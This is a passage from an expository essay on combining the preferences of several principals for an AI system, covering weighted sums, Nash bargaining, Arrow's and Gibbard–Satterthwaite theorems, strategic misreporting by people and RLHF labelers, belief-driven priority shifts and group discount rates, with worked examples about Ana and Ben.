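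In some problems a small weight reproduces strict priority exactly. If the menu is (10, 0), (10, 5) and (9, 8), any w between 0 and 1/4 selects (10, 5). *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) proves that in linear problems, where the objectives and constraints contain no squares or products of the variables, the weighted sum and strict priority have the same solutions once the ratio of the weights passes a finite bound. Unlike earlier bounds, this one depends only on the coefficients and not on the amounts in the constraints, such as the hours of computing available to share. A designer could therefore set Ben's weight once and keep it as those amounts change.

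*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), a paper on robot motion planning, shows that no fixed weights guarantee the strict-priority choice when costs vary continuously. The same problem arises in the office when discomfort is measured by squared distance, as before. The best setting is then 20 + 4w degrees, but strict priority requires exactly 20 degrees, with the blind down as Ben wants. Any positive w puts the blind down but makes the temperature slightly too high. With w = 0, the temperature is right, but the blind may be up.

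A weighted sum can still represent strict priority if the weights are not limited to ordinary numbers. *Informed deep hierarchical classification* (2024) states that strict priority is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each weight is infinitesimal compared with the one before. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number, so Ben's weight would be positive but below 0.01, 0.0001 and so on.

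Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover strict priority, because strict priority violates continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list. If (10, 5) is better than (10, 0), and (10, 0) is better than (9, 8), then continuity requires some lottery between (10, 5) and (9, 8) to be better than (10, 0). Under strict priority, none is. Even a one-in-a-million chance of (9, 8) lowers Ana's expected utility from 10 to 9.999999, so the system chooses (10, 0), although the lottery would almost certainly have given Ben 5 and Ana the same 10.

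Ranking Ben strictly second therefore gives him very little when outcomes are uncertain. His wishes count only when Ana's options are exactly tied, which will rarely happen because almost any action will change her prospects at least slightly. A weight of 0.01 would get him the 5 in the same situation. The two rules agree in the limit, but a system at w = 0.01 may treat Ben much better than one that strictly ranks him second.

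### Bargaining power

A bargaining model starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. John Nash proposed in 1950 that a solution should meet four conditions. It should leave no gain unused, treat parties in identical positions the same, not depend on the units used to measure utility, and stay the same when unchosen options are removed. The only rule that meets all four maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

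Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, dropped the requirement of identical treatment and worked out which solutions remain. With d₁ and d₂ for the disagreement payoffs, they maximize

(U₁ − d₁)^(1 − α) × (U₂ − d₂)^α,

where α is Ben's bargaining power. Kalai also showed that these solutions arise from Nash's original one when one makes copies of the bargainers. As Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, explains the result, a party's power corresponds to its number of copies. A power of 0.01 puts Ben in the position of one bargainer facing 99 Anas.

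Unlike a weight, bargaining power doesn't depend on the units of utility. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the country's is t, and both get 0 if talks fail. With equal bargaining power the tariff is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 if the Union's payoff doubles to 2(1 − t). But the equally weighted sum of payoffs becomes 2 − t, which is highest when the tariff is zero. So we need a scale for Ben's utility to say that he has little weight, but not to say that he has little bargaining power.

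Ben's influence can also fade smoothly with his bargaining power where it doesn't with his weight. If the first menu allows lotteries between (10, 0) and (9, 8), and both parties get 0 if they disagree, the bargaining solution picks (9, 8) with probability 10α for any α up to 0.1. Ben's expected utility is then 80α, so he gets 4 at α = 0.05, while a weight of 0.05 gets him nothing. The second menu still has a tie at α = 0, where Ben's gain no longer affects the product, but any positive α gives him his 5.

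### What a veto leaves behind

Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 units to divide and each wants as many as possible. If Ben refuses to agree, he gets 30 and Ana gets nothing, so an agreement creates a surplus of 70. If Ben takes s of the surplus, the solution maximizes (70 − s)^(1 − α) × s^α. Its logarithm is (1 − α)ln(70 − s) + α ln s, which is the third menu with 70 units to share, so s = 70α. Ben gets 30 + 70α in total.

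| Case | Ben gets | Ana gets |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 65 | 35 |
| α = 0.1 | 37 | 63 |
| α = 0.01 | 30.7 | 69.3 |
| α = 0, Ben can refuse | 30 | 70 |
| Ana is the only principal | — | 100 |

*Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (2020) describes the calculation as two steps. Each party first gets what it would have without an agreement, and the parties then split the rest according to their bargaining power. A party that loses bargaining power therefore loses only some or all of its share of the rest.

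The same formula results if Ana and Ben draw lots to decide who dictates the division. *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) uses this comparison to characterize the solution for each value of α. Ben dictates with probability α and takes all 100. Otherwise Ana dictates, but she has to leave Ben at least the 30 he could get by refusing. His expected share is 100α + 30(1 − α) = 30 + 70α. At α = 0 Ana always dictates, but Ben still gets 30 because she needs his consent.

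That case is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as Anbarci and Sun note. Ana offers 30, and Ben does equally well by accepting or refusing, so the result depends on another tie. If he refuses out of spite or by mistake, Ana loses 70, so she might prudently offer 31.

Ben's share approaches 30 as his bargaining power falls to zero, and it is 30 at zero, so its limit in α is regular. Ana's share jumps from 70 to 100 in the last step of the table, when she no longer needs anyone's consent. Shrinking Ben's weight wouldn't remove this jump either. A system that maximizes a weighted sum of the two shares would give Ben nothing when his weight w is below 1/2, but if he can refuse, it has to give him 30 at every such weight.

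This comparison assumes that the 100 units are available without Ben. If Ana could produce only 60 alone, losing him as a partner would still cause a jump, but downward, from 70 to 60.

Ben either has a veto or doesn't, but the veto's value can change gradually. If refusing gets him d units instead of 30, he receives d + (100 − d)α, which goes to zero as d and α both do. When both are zero, he can still refuse but gains nothing by it, and Ana gets the same 100 as she would alone. Making Ben a weak negotiator brings the result close to the one-principal case only if he also loses his veto or gains almost nothing by using it.

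## Do voting paradoxes and misreporting begin abruptly at two principals?

So far the system has had accurate information about how strongly Ana and Ben feel about each outcome. In practice it may have only their rankings of the options, and it has to rely on what they report. Two theorems from voting theory cover these situations. Each shows that several attractive yes-or-no properties can't all hold at once, so the theorems are natural places to look for a singular limit.

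### Arrow's theorem with one voter and with two

Suppose the system can run three jobs overnight (a backup, a report and a software update) and must prioritize them. It asks each principal to rank the jobs without ties, then combines the rankings by some rule. Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem concerns five conditions on that rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four of them and includes the fifth, transitivity, in its definition of a coherent ranking.

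| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every combination of rankings |
| Transitivity | If the result puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z |
| Unanimity | If everyone ranks x above y, so does the result |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of x and y in the result depends only on how each person orders x and y |
| Non-dictatorship | The result does not always follow one fixed person |

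Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are at least three options.

If Ana is the only voter, a rule that copies her ranking meets every condition except non-dictatorship. Unanimity requires this rule, because whatever Ana prefers, every voter prefers. So the five conditions conflict even with one voter, but the conflict is harmless because there are no other voters for Ana to overrule.

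Once Ben joins Ana as a principal, a dictatorship ignores one of them. The obvious compromise is to divide the decisions. Say Ana decides between backup and report, and Ben decides between report and update. If Ana ranks update, backup, report and Ben ranks report, update, backup, the system puts backup above report because of Ana and report above update because of Ben. But both of them want update above backup, and following that shared preference completes a cycle, so no job comes first.

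No other division works either. Suppose the system puts backup above report when Ana does and Ben doesn't. Let Ana rank backup, report, update and Ben rank report, update, backup. The system puts backup above report by assumption and report above update because both principals do, so by transitivity it must put backup above update. Only Ana prefers that order, so by independence she must win whenever she prefers backup to update and Ben disagrees. Now let Ana rank update, backup, report, with Ben's ranking unchanged. The system must put update above backup because both principals do, and it still puts backup above report, so it must put update above report. Again, only Ana prefers that order. Each kind of disagreement that Ana wins gives her two more, and repeating the argument gives her all six. If Ben wins the original disagreement instead, the same steps make him the dictator.

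*Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (Mossel, 2018) also starts from two voters and three options, then extends the proof to any number of voters and options. Its central step shows that if one voter can tip the result on one pair of options and a different voter can tip it on another pair, some combination of votes must produce a cycle.

The general impossibility begins to matter at two voters, but Condorcet's paradox, the best-known voting paradox, needs at least three voters to produce its cycle of majority preferences. With two voters, one option beats another under strict majority rule only if both prefer it, and these shared preferences can't form a cycle because each voter's ranking is transitive. When Ana and Ben disagree about a pair, the result is a tie. With three voters who rank a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

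### How often a rule fails

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a non-dictatorial rule that meets independence and unanimity gives a non-transitive result for at least one combination of rankings. Three options have six possible rankings, so n voters have 6ⁿ combinations. If all are equally likely, the probability of a non-transitive result is at least 6⁻ⁿ, or 1/36 for two voters.

With two voters, there are six kinds of disagreement. A rule lets either Ana or Ben win each kind, so there are 64 possible rules. Two are dictatorships, and the other 62 each fail in at least two of the 36 combinations of rankings. One rule that fails in exactly two keeps a default order of backup, report, update, and reverses a pair only if both people want it reversed. So unless one person dictates, the minimum failure rate jumps from zero to 1/18 when Ben is added.

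No rule for two people and three options can come arbitrarily close to dictatorship. If Ben wins even one kind of disagreement, the result differs from Ana's ranking in at least a quarter of the combinations. Rules for larger groups can approach dictatorship gradually. One example applies the earlier rule, under which Ana loses only when all her colleagues oppose her, to each pair of options.

| Ana's colleagues | Result differs from Ana's ranking | Result is a cycle |
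|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 30% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.29% | 0.094% |

The rule breaks Arrow's conditions in every row, but by the last row it does so less than once in a thousand combinations. Mossel (2018) observes in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* that, in general, a rule can't fail more often than it differs from some rule that never fails.

The converse is much harder to prove. Mossel proved that rules at any given distance from those that never fail have a minimum failure rate that doesn't depend on the number of voters. So a fair rule can't have a failure rate close to zero, even in a large electorate, where 6⁻ⁿ is minute. The rules that never fail are dictatorships, rules that put some options above others however people vote, and combinations of the two.

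Keller (2018) sharpened this relationship in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. With three options, a rule that meets independence and fails with probability at most about Cε³, where C is a constant, lies within ε of a dictatorship or of breaching unanimity. The exponent 3 is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. For rules that treat all options alike, Gil Kalai had already shown that the failure rate is at least proportional to the distance from dictatorship. Because C is extremely small, Keller's theorem gives no useful failure rate for an actual group. It does show that, although the impossibility begins abruptly as voters are added, the minimum failure rate rises gradually as a rule moves away from dictatorship.

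All these rates assume that people choose their rankings randomly and independently, which real principals don't. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measured how far common voting rules depart from independence and unanimity in 1,070 Scottish local elections. Their independence score is 1 if removing a candidate never changes the order of the rest, and 0.95 if removing one changes that order by an average of 5 percent of a complete reversal. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, consistently scored highest on both measures, though it fails Arrow's independence condition.

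Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the weighted sums in Harsanyi's theorem, because they use strengths of preference as well as rankings. If the system has Ana's and Ben's utilities on a common scale, a weighted sum is transitive, respects unanimity and compares two options without reference to a third. But the system must first obtain those utilities, and people can exaggerate them.

### Votes with unequal weights

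A vote can also give people unequal weights without using strengths of preference. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third principal, Chloe, hold 100 votes between them, and a proposal needs 51. For each person, the Banzhaf index counts the winning groups that would lose without that person, then expresses the counts as shares.

| Votes (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Winning groups | Shares of power |
|---|---|---|
| 51, 48, 1 | Every group that includes Ana | 100%, 0%, 0% |
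| 50, 49, 1 | Ana and Ben; Ana and Chloe; all three | 60%, 20%, 20% |

In the second case Ana is essential to all three winning groups, while Ben and Chloe are each essential to one. Moving a single vote from Ana to Ben raises Chloe's power from zero to one fifth, the same as Ben's, although she still has one vote and he has 49.

This jump is well away from the one-principal case. If Ana and Ben are the only voters, Ben has no power with 49 votes or fewer, a veto with 50 and complete control with 51. Ben's power is constant near zero votes, so its limit there is regular. A designer who sees weights of 51, 48 and 1 can treat Ana as the only principal in these votes. But Chloe's case shows that a voter with a weight of 1 percent can have more than negligible power.

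### When a false ranking pays

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that choose a single winner. If at least three options can win and the rule isn't a dictatorship, then in some situation a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. A sole voter whose favorite always wins cannot gain by doing this.

The Borda count provides an example of misreporting with two principals. Each principal's first, second and third choices get 3, 2 and 1 points, and a random draw settles ties. Ana ranks the jobs backup, report, update, and Ben ranks them report, backup, update. If both report honestly, backup and report tie with 5 points each. If Ben moves backup to the bottom of his ranking, report wins by 5 points to 4. If Ana then moves report to the bottom of hers, all three jobs have 4 points, and the software update, which both of them like least, wins a third of the time.

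The quantitative versions again use distance from dictatorship. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) studied how often a randomly chosen false ranking would benefit a voter when the true rankings are also random. If the rule is at least ε away from every dictatorship and from every rule under which only two options can win, the sum of these probabilities over all voters is at least a constant times ε⁶. For rules that treat the options alike, ε² replaces ε⁶. They also report a result by Dobzinski and Procaccia for two voters and m options. If the rule never elects an option when both voters prefer another, a random manipulation succeeds with probability at least ε/m⁸. With three options and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.5 in 100,000.

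Rules close to dictatorship can be very hard to exploit. Suppose Ana's favorite of three options wins unless ten colleagues all share a different favorite. A colleague can gain by lying only if the other nine share a favorite that isn't Ana's, and he ranks their favorite second and Ana's last. This happens in about one in 5,900 combinations of rankings, and each further colleague makes it rarer. The theorem still applies, but nobody can gain by lying in almost all cases.

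### Averaging two reports

If the system averages reported numbers, as it did with the temperatures, instead of counting rankings, weights can be as small as we like. Suppose the office lights run from 0 to 1. Ana wants them at 0.4, Ben wants them at 0.6, and each wants the setting as close to that level as possible. Each must report a number between 0 and 1, and the system sets the lights to (1 − w) times Ana's report plus w times Ben's.

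If w is 0.1 and both are honest, the setting is 0.42. That is too dark for Ben, so he does best to report 1, the maximum. Ana then reports 1/3, which makes the setting exactly the 0.4 she wants, since 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Neither can gain by changing their report, because Ana has the setting she wants and Ben cannot report anything higher.

| w | Setting if both are honest | Ana reports | Ben reports | Actual setting |
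|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | anything | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.402 | 0.394 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.6 |

The setting stays at Ana's ideal until w passes 0.4. Beyond that her report is stuck at 0, and the setting equals w until it reaches Ben's ideal at 0.6.

As w falls to zero, Ana's report approaches the truth, but Ben's stays at 1. At w = 0 his report has no effect, so he has no reason to lie. His report therefore has a singular limit, even though the setting has a regular one. A system that took the reports at face value would be badly wrong about Ben at any positive weight. At w = 0.1, it would place Ana and Ben 0.67 apart when they are 0.2 apart.

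Reports can also stay far from the truth as the disagreement shrinks. If both people have equal weight, Ana wants 0.4, and Ben wants 0.401, then Ana reports 0, Ben reports 0.802, and the lights go to 0.401. Each report is off by about 0.4, although their preferences differ by only 0.001. If Ben also wanted 0.4, both could report it truthfully.

Lying can be avoided with two principals. In every row with positive w, the actual setting is the median of Ana's ideal, Ben's ideal and w. If the system announces that it will use the median of the two reports and w, it reaches the same settings and nobody gains by lying. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that people may rank the options in any order. Someone who wants 0.4 and always prefers a closer setting can't prefer 0.9 to 0.5.

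### Demonstrations that cost something

An AI system that learns from demonstrations watches what people do instead of asking them. Fickinger and colleagues proved that in their multi-principal assistance games, people can still have reason to mislead the system. If the demonstrations matter little to people compared with what the system does later, and its response involves no chance, honest demonstration is always best only when one person dictates the outcome or only two outcomes are possible. If the response can involve chance, honesty is also always best when the system chooses at random among such rules, or lets one person choose from a fixed set of lotteries.

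A common learning method was tested in a simulated world of 30 squares, where rewards depended on three features. One simulated person cared about the first two features. That person's best choice was to demonstrate honestly when the other person cared only about the first feature, but not when the other cared only about the third. So whether a person gains by misleading the robot depends on whom they share it with.

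In a follow-up with Critch, Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can quickly find the best false demonstration when the robot matches the average features of all the demonstrations. Ana makes the same calculation with the lights. To bring the average of N demonstrations to her ideal, she multiplies that ideal by N, subtracts everyone else's features and gets as close to the result as she can. The researchers also discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters had it making racist remarks within a day, partly by feeding it extreme messages.

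Honest demonstrations can also reveal too little. With one perfectly rational person, a robot that watches and then copies has zero regret. With several, their July 2020 paper proves that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose Ana values actions A, B and C at 0.51, 0 and 0.49, and Ben values them at 0, 0.51 and 0.49. The robot sees them choose only A and B, which each have an average utility of 0.255, and never learns that C would average 0.49. This regret also disappears before Ben's weight reaches zero, because A is the best action once his weight is below about 4 percent.

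The proposed remedy for lying is shared control. Each person operates the robot for a while, so anyone who pretends to prefer a worse action gets that action during their turns. Suppose the robot then acts once, choosing the action that most people demonstrated most often. To change their vote, a person must choose falsely in about half of their T turns. If their favorite action is worth at most C and beats the next best by at least ε, they lose about Tε/2 by lying and can gain no more than C. Honesty is therefore best once T exceeds 2C/ε, which is 60 turns for C = 0.6 and ε = 0.02. The drawback is that during those turns the robot serves whoever is operating it, not the group.

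They also give a separate method that gets people to reveal their full rankings. Its distortion, the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare delivered, is at most on the order of √(M log M) for M actions.

The follow-up paper measures how lying declines as people care more about their own demonstrations. Three people vote on three options, a random draw settles ties, and each person's utilities add up to 1. If two of them vote for different options and the third honestly votes for the remaining one, the three-way tie gives the third voter an average utility of 1/3. Voting for their second choice instead is better if its utility is more than 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible utilities. If the voter also receives the option they vote for, and it matters to them as much as the group's result, the share falls to a ninth. With whole-number rewards of at most M, lying never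 helps once the demonstration matters more than M times as much as the robot's action.

Even a slight dislike of misreporting changes the limit in the lighting example. Suppose exaggerating by 0.1 is as unpleasant for Ben as having the lights 0.005 further from his ideal. The exaggeration moves the lights by only 0.1w, so he tells the truth whenever w is below 0.05. Ana still misreports slightly, giving 0.398 when w is 0.01, but her distortion shrinks to zero as w does, so both reports have a regular limit.

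### Strategic feedback to language models

Companies train language models partly on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats these people as strategic once they understand how the system combines their comparisons. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes work that, for this reason, treats the combination of preferences as a game.

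In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that two existing methods for learning from diverse labelers give those labelers a reason to lie. Under one of the methods, a single dishonest labeler can reduce everyone's average welfare from near its maximum to almost nothing. In their example, a labeler who disagrees with all the others pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

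Preventing lies altogether can also reduce welfare. With k labelers, any method under which honesty is always best delivers, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. The limit is all of it for one labeler, half for two and a third for three, so the same formula applies to one labeler and to many, as in Cournot's market.

The bound assumes that all labelers count equally. If Ben has weight w and utilities run from 0 to 1, the system can obey Ana alone. She then has no reason to lie, and the weighted total falls short of the best possible by at most w. The loss from guaranteeing honesty therefore approaches zero as Ben's weight does.

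Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each labeler's preferences separately and taking the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. If the system can vary the features independently, the remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each labeler provides more comparisons. The method approaches the best achievable welfare only if the number of labelers also grows, so it helps less with two.

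Under random dictatorship, the system picks each person with a fixed probability and does what the chosen person wants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies this lottery to AI systems that answer many queries. If utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, as the paper assumes, nobody gains by lying, whatever the probabilities, as long as the designer sets them in advance. A single model with random responses can also match the lottery's average effect on everyone, exactly or as closely as one likes. If Ben's probability is 0.01, he decides one query in a hundred, and his influence falls in proportion to that probability.

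In the lighting example, the lottery would prevent exaggerated reports but cause more discomfort than they do. If discomfort is measured by squared distance and weighted 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben, the total is 0.0036 when the system averages honest reports and 0.0040 when it averages the exaggerated ones. The expected total is 0.0072 when it picks Ana's ideal nine times in ten and Ben's otherwise.

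The lottery's worst-case welfare loss has a singular limit as the weight on Ben's welfare goes to zero. If only Ana's welfare counts and she decides 99 percent of queries, a bound that Wojtowicz and colleagues derive implies that the system delivers at least 98 percent of the best achievable welfare. Once Ben's welfare has any positive weight, no percentage is guaranteed. He may care enormously about something, as he did when he was ill, while Ana slightly prefers the opposite, and the lottery will still follow Ana 99 times in 100.

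Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems or language model responses. In all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare.

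## What happens when principals differ in beliefs or patience over a long horizon?

So far we have looked at one decision at a time and assumed that Ana and Ben agree on how likely every outcome is. But a system that works for them for years makes many decisions. They may disagree about what it will encounter or how much next year matters compared with this one, and even small differences of either kind can add up.

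### Mixing two decision problems

Critch and Russell treat each principal's view of the system's task as a complete decision problem. Ana and Ben each have their own utility function and their own probabilities for how the world will respond to the system's actions and what the system will observe. Their problems share only the possible actions, the possible observations and the number of steps. Before the system starts, Ana and Ben together choose a policy that prescribes an action for every possible history of observations. Each knows what the other believes but sees no reason to revise their own beliefs because of it.

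A third problem begins with a hidden random draw. With probability 1 − w, the world works as Ana believes and the goal is to maximize her utility; otherwise, it works as Ben believes and the goal is to maximize his. According to the paper's mixture lemma, a policy is Pareto-optimal for Ana and Ben exactly when it is optimal for this mixture for some value of w. As before, both weights must be positive to rule out ties. The lemma holds because a policy's expected utility in the mixture is (1 − w) times the utility Ana expects from it plus w times the utility Ben expects, so maximizing it means maximizing a weighted sum in which each person uses their own probabilities.

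An agent facing the mixture would learn about the hidden draw as it went along. If Ben had given the observations so far twice the probability that Ana gave them, the odds that the draw favored Ben would double. But the draw also settles whose utility counts, so Ben's priority relative to Ana's doubles too. At every step, a Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes

(1 − w) × P₁ × E₁ + w × P₂ × E₂.

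P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that Ana and Ben originally assigned to everything the system has observed, given its actions. E₁ and E₂ are the utilities they now expect. If Ana and Ben have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are equal and cancel, which leaves the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

The hidden draw is an odd fiction because it ties being right about the world to having the right goals. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the paper, stresses that nobody has to believe in it. The shift in priority follows from Pareto optimality alone. If the policy could include another bet that Ana and Ben would both like to make, it is not yet Pareto-optimal.

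### Betting on the color of a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

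No fixed pair of weights produces this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is above 2/3, she gets the whole cake whatever its color. If it is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake, and in between the robot splits it. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the color to choose between them, but one person would still expect at most 20.

Suppose Alice and Bob are less confident, and each gives their own color a probability of p. The bet is then worth 30p to each, which is better than the 20 from splitting only if p is above 2/3. At 60 percent the bet is worth 18, so the robot should split the cake whatever its color, as it would if Alice and Bob agreed. In this example, betting stops being worthwhile well before the disagreement ends.

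Small disagreements still shift the priorities, however, and several together can change a decision that none would change alone. At 60 percent, a red cake makes Alice's priority 1.5 times Bob's, short of the factor of 2 she needs to get the whole cake. If the robot then made a second, independent observation about which they disagreed equally, and Alice was right again, the factor would reach 2.25 and she would get all of it.

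The threshold also depends on the cake being divisible only into halves. If the robot can divide it in any proportion, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their share, shares equal priorities, as they did for the divisible good. When p is 0.6, Alice gets 60 percent of a red cake and 40 percent of a green one. Any disagreement then makes some bet worthwhile, but when p is 0.5 + δ each person gains only about 2δ², so for a single decision the gain from betting shrinks smoothly to zero as beliefs converge.

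### A coin that nobody cares about

Suppose the office heating system receives the result of a coin toss at every step. The coin has nothing to do with the heating. Ben thinks it lands heads with probability 0.5 + δ, and Ana thinks 0.5 − δ. Ben is right, and he starts with a weight of 0.01.

If δ is 0.05, Ben gives heads a probability of 0.55 and Ana gives it 0.45. Each head multiplies the ratio of Ben's priority to Ana's by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each tail divides it by the same number. The ratio starts at 1/99, so it reaches 1 when heads lead tails by 23. The lead grows by 0.1 per toss on average, so this takes about 230 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 150.

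In general, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

2δ × ln((0.5 + δ)/(0.5 − δ)) ≈ 8δ²

per toss, and it has to rise by ln 99, or about 4.6. Because δ is squared, a disagreement one tenth the size takes a hundred times as long to have the same effect. At δ = 0.005, Ben reaches equal priority after about 23,000 tosses. The table gives his priority when heads come up at exactly the expected rate.

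| Tosses | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.0005 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6.9% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.2% | 1% |

Ben's priority returns to 1 percent along any row as δ shrinks, but it approaches 100 percent down any column except the last if the table continues far enough. His limiting priority therefore depends on which limit is taken first. If Ana still wants 20 degrees and Ben 24, the best thermostat setting at δ = 0.05 rises with his priority, from 20.04 degrees at the start to 22 after about 230 tosses and almost 24 after 1,000.

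The group's forecast for the coin approaches 0.5 as δ shrinks, whatever the horizon, because it is an average of the two people's probabilities and so stays between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ. The order of limits matters for the thermostat because Ana and Ben also want different temperatures.

Ana had good reason to accept this policy because she thought there was only about a 1 percent chance that heads would ever get 23 ahead, and she expected her own priority to rise from 99 percent toward 100.

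The same process occurs in markets without anyone designing it. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) consider equally patient traders with logarithmic utility who bet on a repeated event with two possible results. After each result, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that result, which is also the rule for Ben's priority. If one trader has correct beliefs, their share of the wealth approaches 100 percent. If nobody does, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with almost all the wealth.

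When two people are equally far from the truth, neither has a lasting advantage. If the coin is in fact fair, the logarithm of the ratio of Ana's priority to Ben's has no average trend, but its random swings grow with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses at δ = 0.05, the swings are typically about 20 in size, so one of the two will probably hold nearly all the priority at that point, even though neither predicted better on average.

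### Different discount rates

Differences in patience have a similar effect. Suppose Ana and Ben now have the same beliefs, but Ana discounts future utility at 5 percent a year and Ben at 1 percent. Ana has a weight of 0.99 and Ben 0.01. If the system can provide a benefit that gives each of them one unit of utility in year t, its value to the group today is

0.99e^(−0.05t) + 0.01e^(−0.01t).

The group's effective discount rate is the rate at which this total shrinks from one year to the next.

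| Years ahead | Ben's share of the total | Group's effective rate | Ana's rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.96% | 5% |
| 50 | 7% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 100 | 36% | 3.6% | 5% |
| 115 | 50% | 3.0% | 5% |
| 200 | 97% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 5% |

Ana's term shrinks 4 percentage points a year faster than Ben's, so the two are equal after (ln 99)/0.04, or about 115 years. A benefit 200 years away is worth about 31 times as much to the group as to Ana alone.

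Making Ben's weight smaller only postpones this. With a weight of one in a million, the effective rate reaches 3 percent after about 345 years. Bringing his discount rate closer to Ana's works better, because the group's rate always lies between the two. If Ben's rate were 4.9 percent, the group's would never fall below that. The effective rate therefore has a regular limit at any horizon as the difference in patience disappears. As Ben's weight disappears, however, the result depends on whether the weight goes to zero or the horizon goes to infinity first.

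*Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) proved a general version of this result, though for someone unsure of interest rates in the distant future. Such a person should average the discount factors, which convert future benefits into present ones, instead of the rates. The factors for high rates shrink fastest, so in the far future only the scenario with the lowest rate still matters.

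A declining rate can also arise with only one decision maker, as in Weitzman's problem. If Ana were alone and thought there was a 99 percent chance that the right rate was 5 percent and a 1 percent chance that it was 1 percent, she would get the same numbers as the group in the table. A sole principal stays at 5 percent forever only if she has no doubts about it. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman later applied the method to disagreement among experts, using a survey of 2,160 economists. Even if each of them believes in a constant rate, the spread in their opinions makes the effective rate decline significantly over time.

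*Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) studies a group that can redistribute consumption among its members. In an efficient arrangement, impatient members consume more early on and patient members consume more later. The group's discount rate at any time is a weighted average of its members' rates, with more weight on members who are more tolerant of fluctuations in their consumption. People usually tolerate a given fluctuation better when they consume more, so the weights shift toward the patient members over time and the group's rate declines. In one example with two members, whose rates are 20 and 5 percent, the group's rate drops from nearly 20 percent to nearly 5 percent around the ninth year.

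This is not necessarily bad for the impatient member, who has already had the larger share when it mattered most to them. Ana discounts a benefit in year 115 to about 0.3 percent of its value, so by her present standards she loses very little if Ben gets equal priority then.

Beliefs and patience can also offset each other. According to *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006), they alone determine whose consumption vanishes in the long run under any Pareto-optimal allocation. *The Market Organism* combines them into an index equal to the logarithm of a person's discount factor minus a measure of how far their beliefs are from the truth. The consumption of anyone whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes. With one coin toss a year and δ = 0.05, being wrong lowers Ana's index about as much as raising her discount rate by 2 percentage points would. If her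 rate were 1 percent and Ben's were 5 percent, she would end up with nearly everything despite being wrong about the coin.

### Plans that a group later wants to change

A group with a declining discount rate may not stick to its plans. Gollier and Zeckhauser avoid this problem by assuming that members can commit to a plan at the start. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) examine what happens if the group reapplies the same weights each day.

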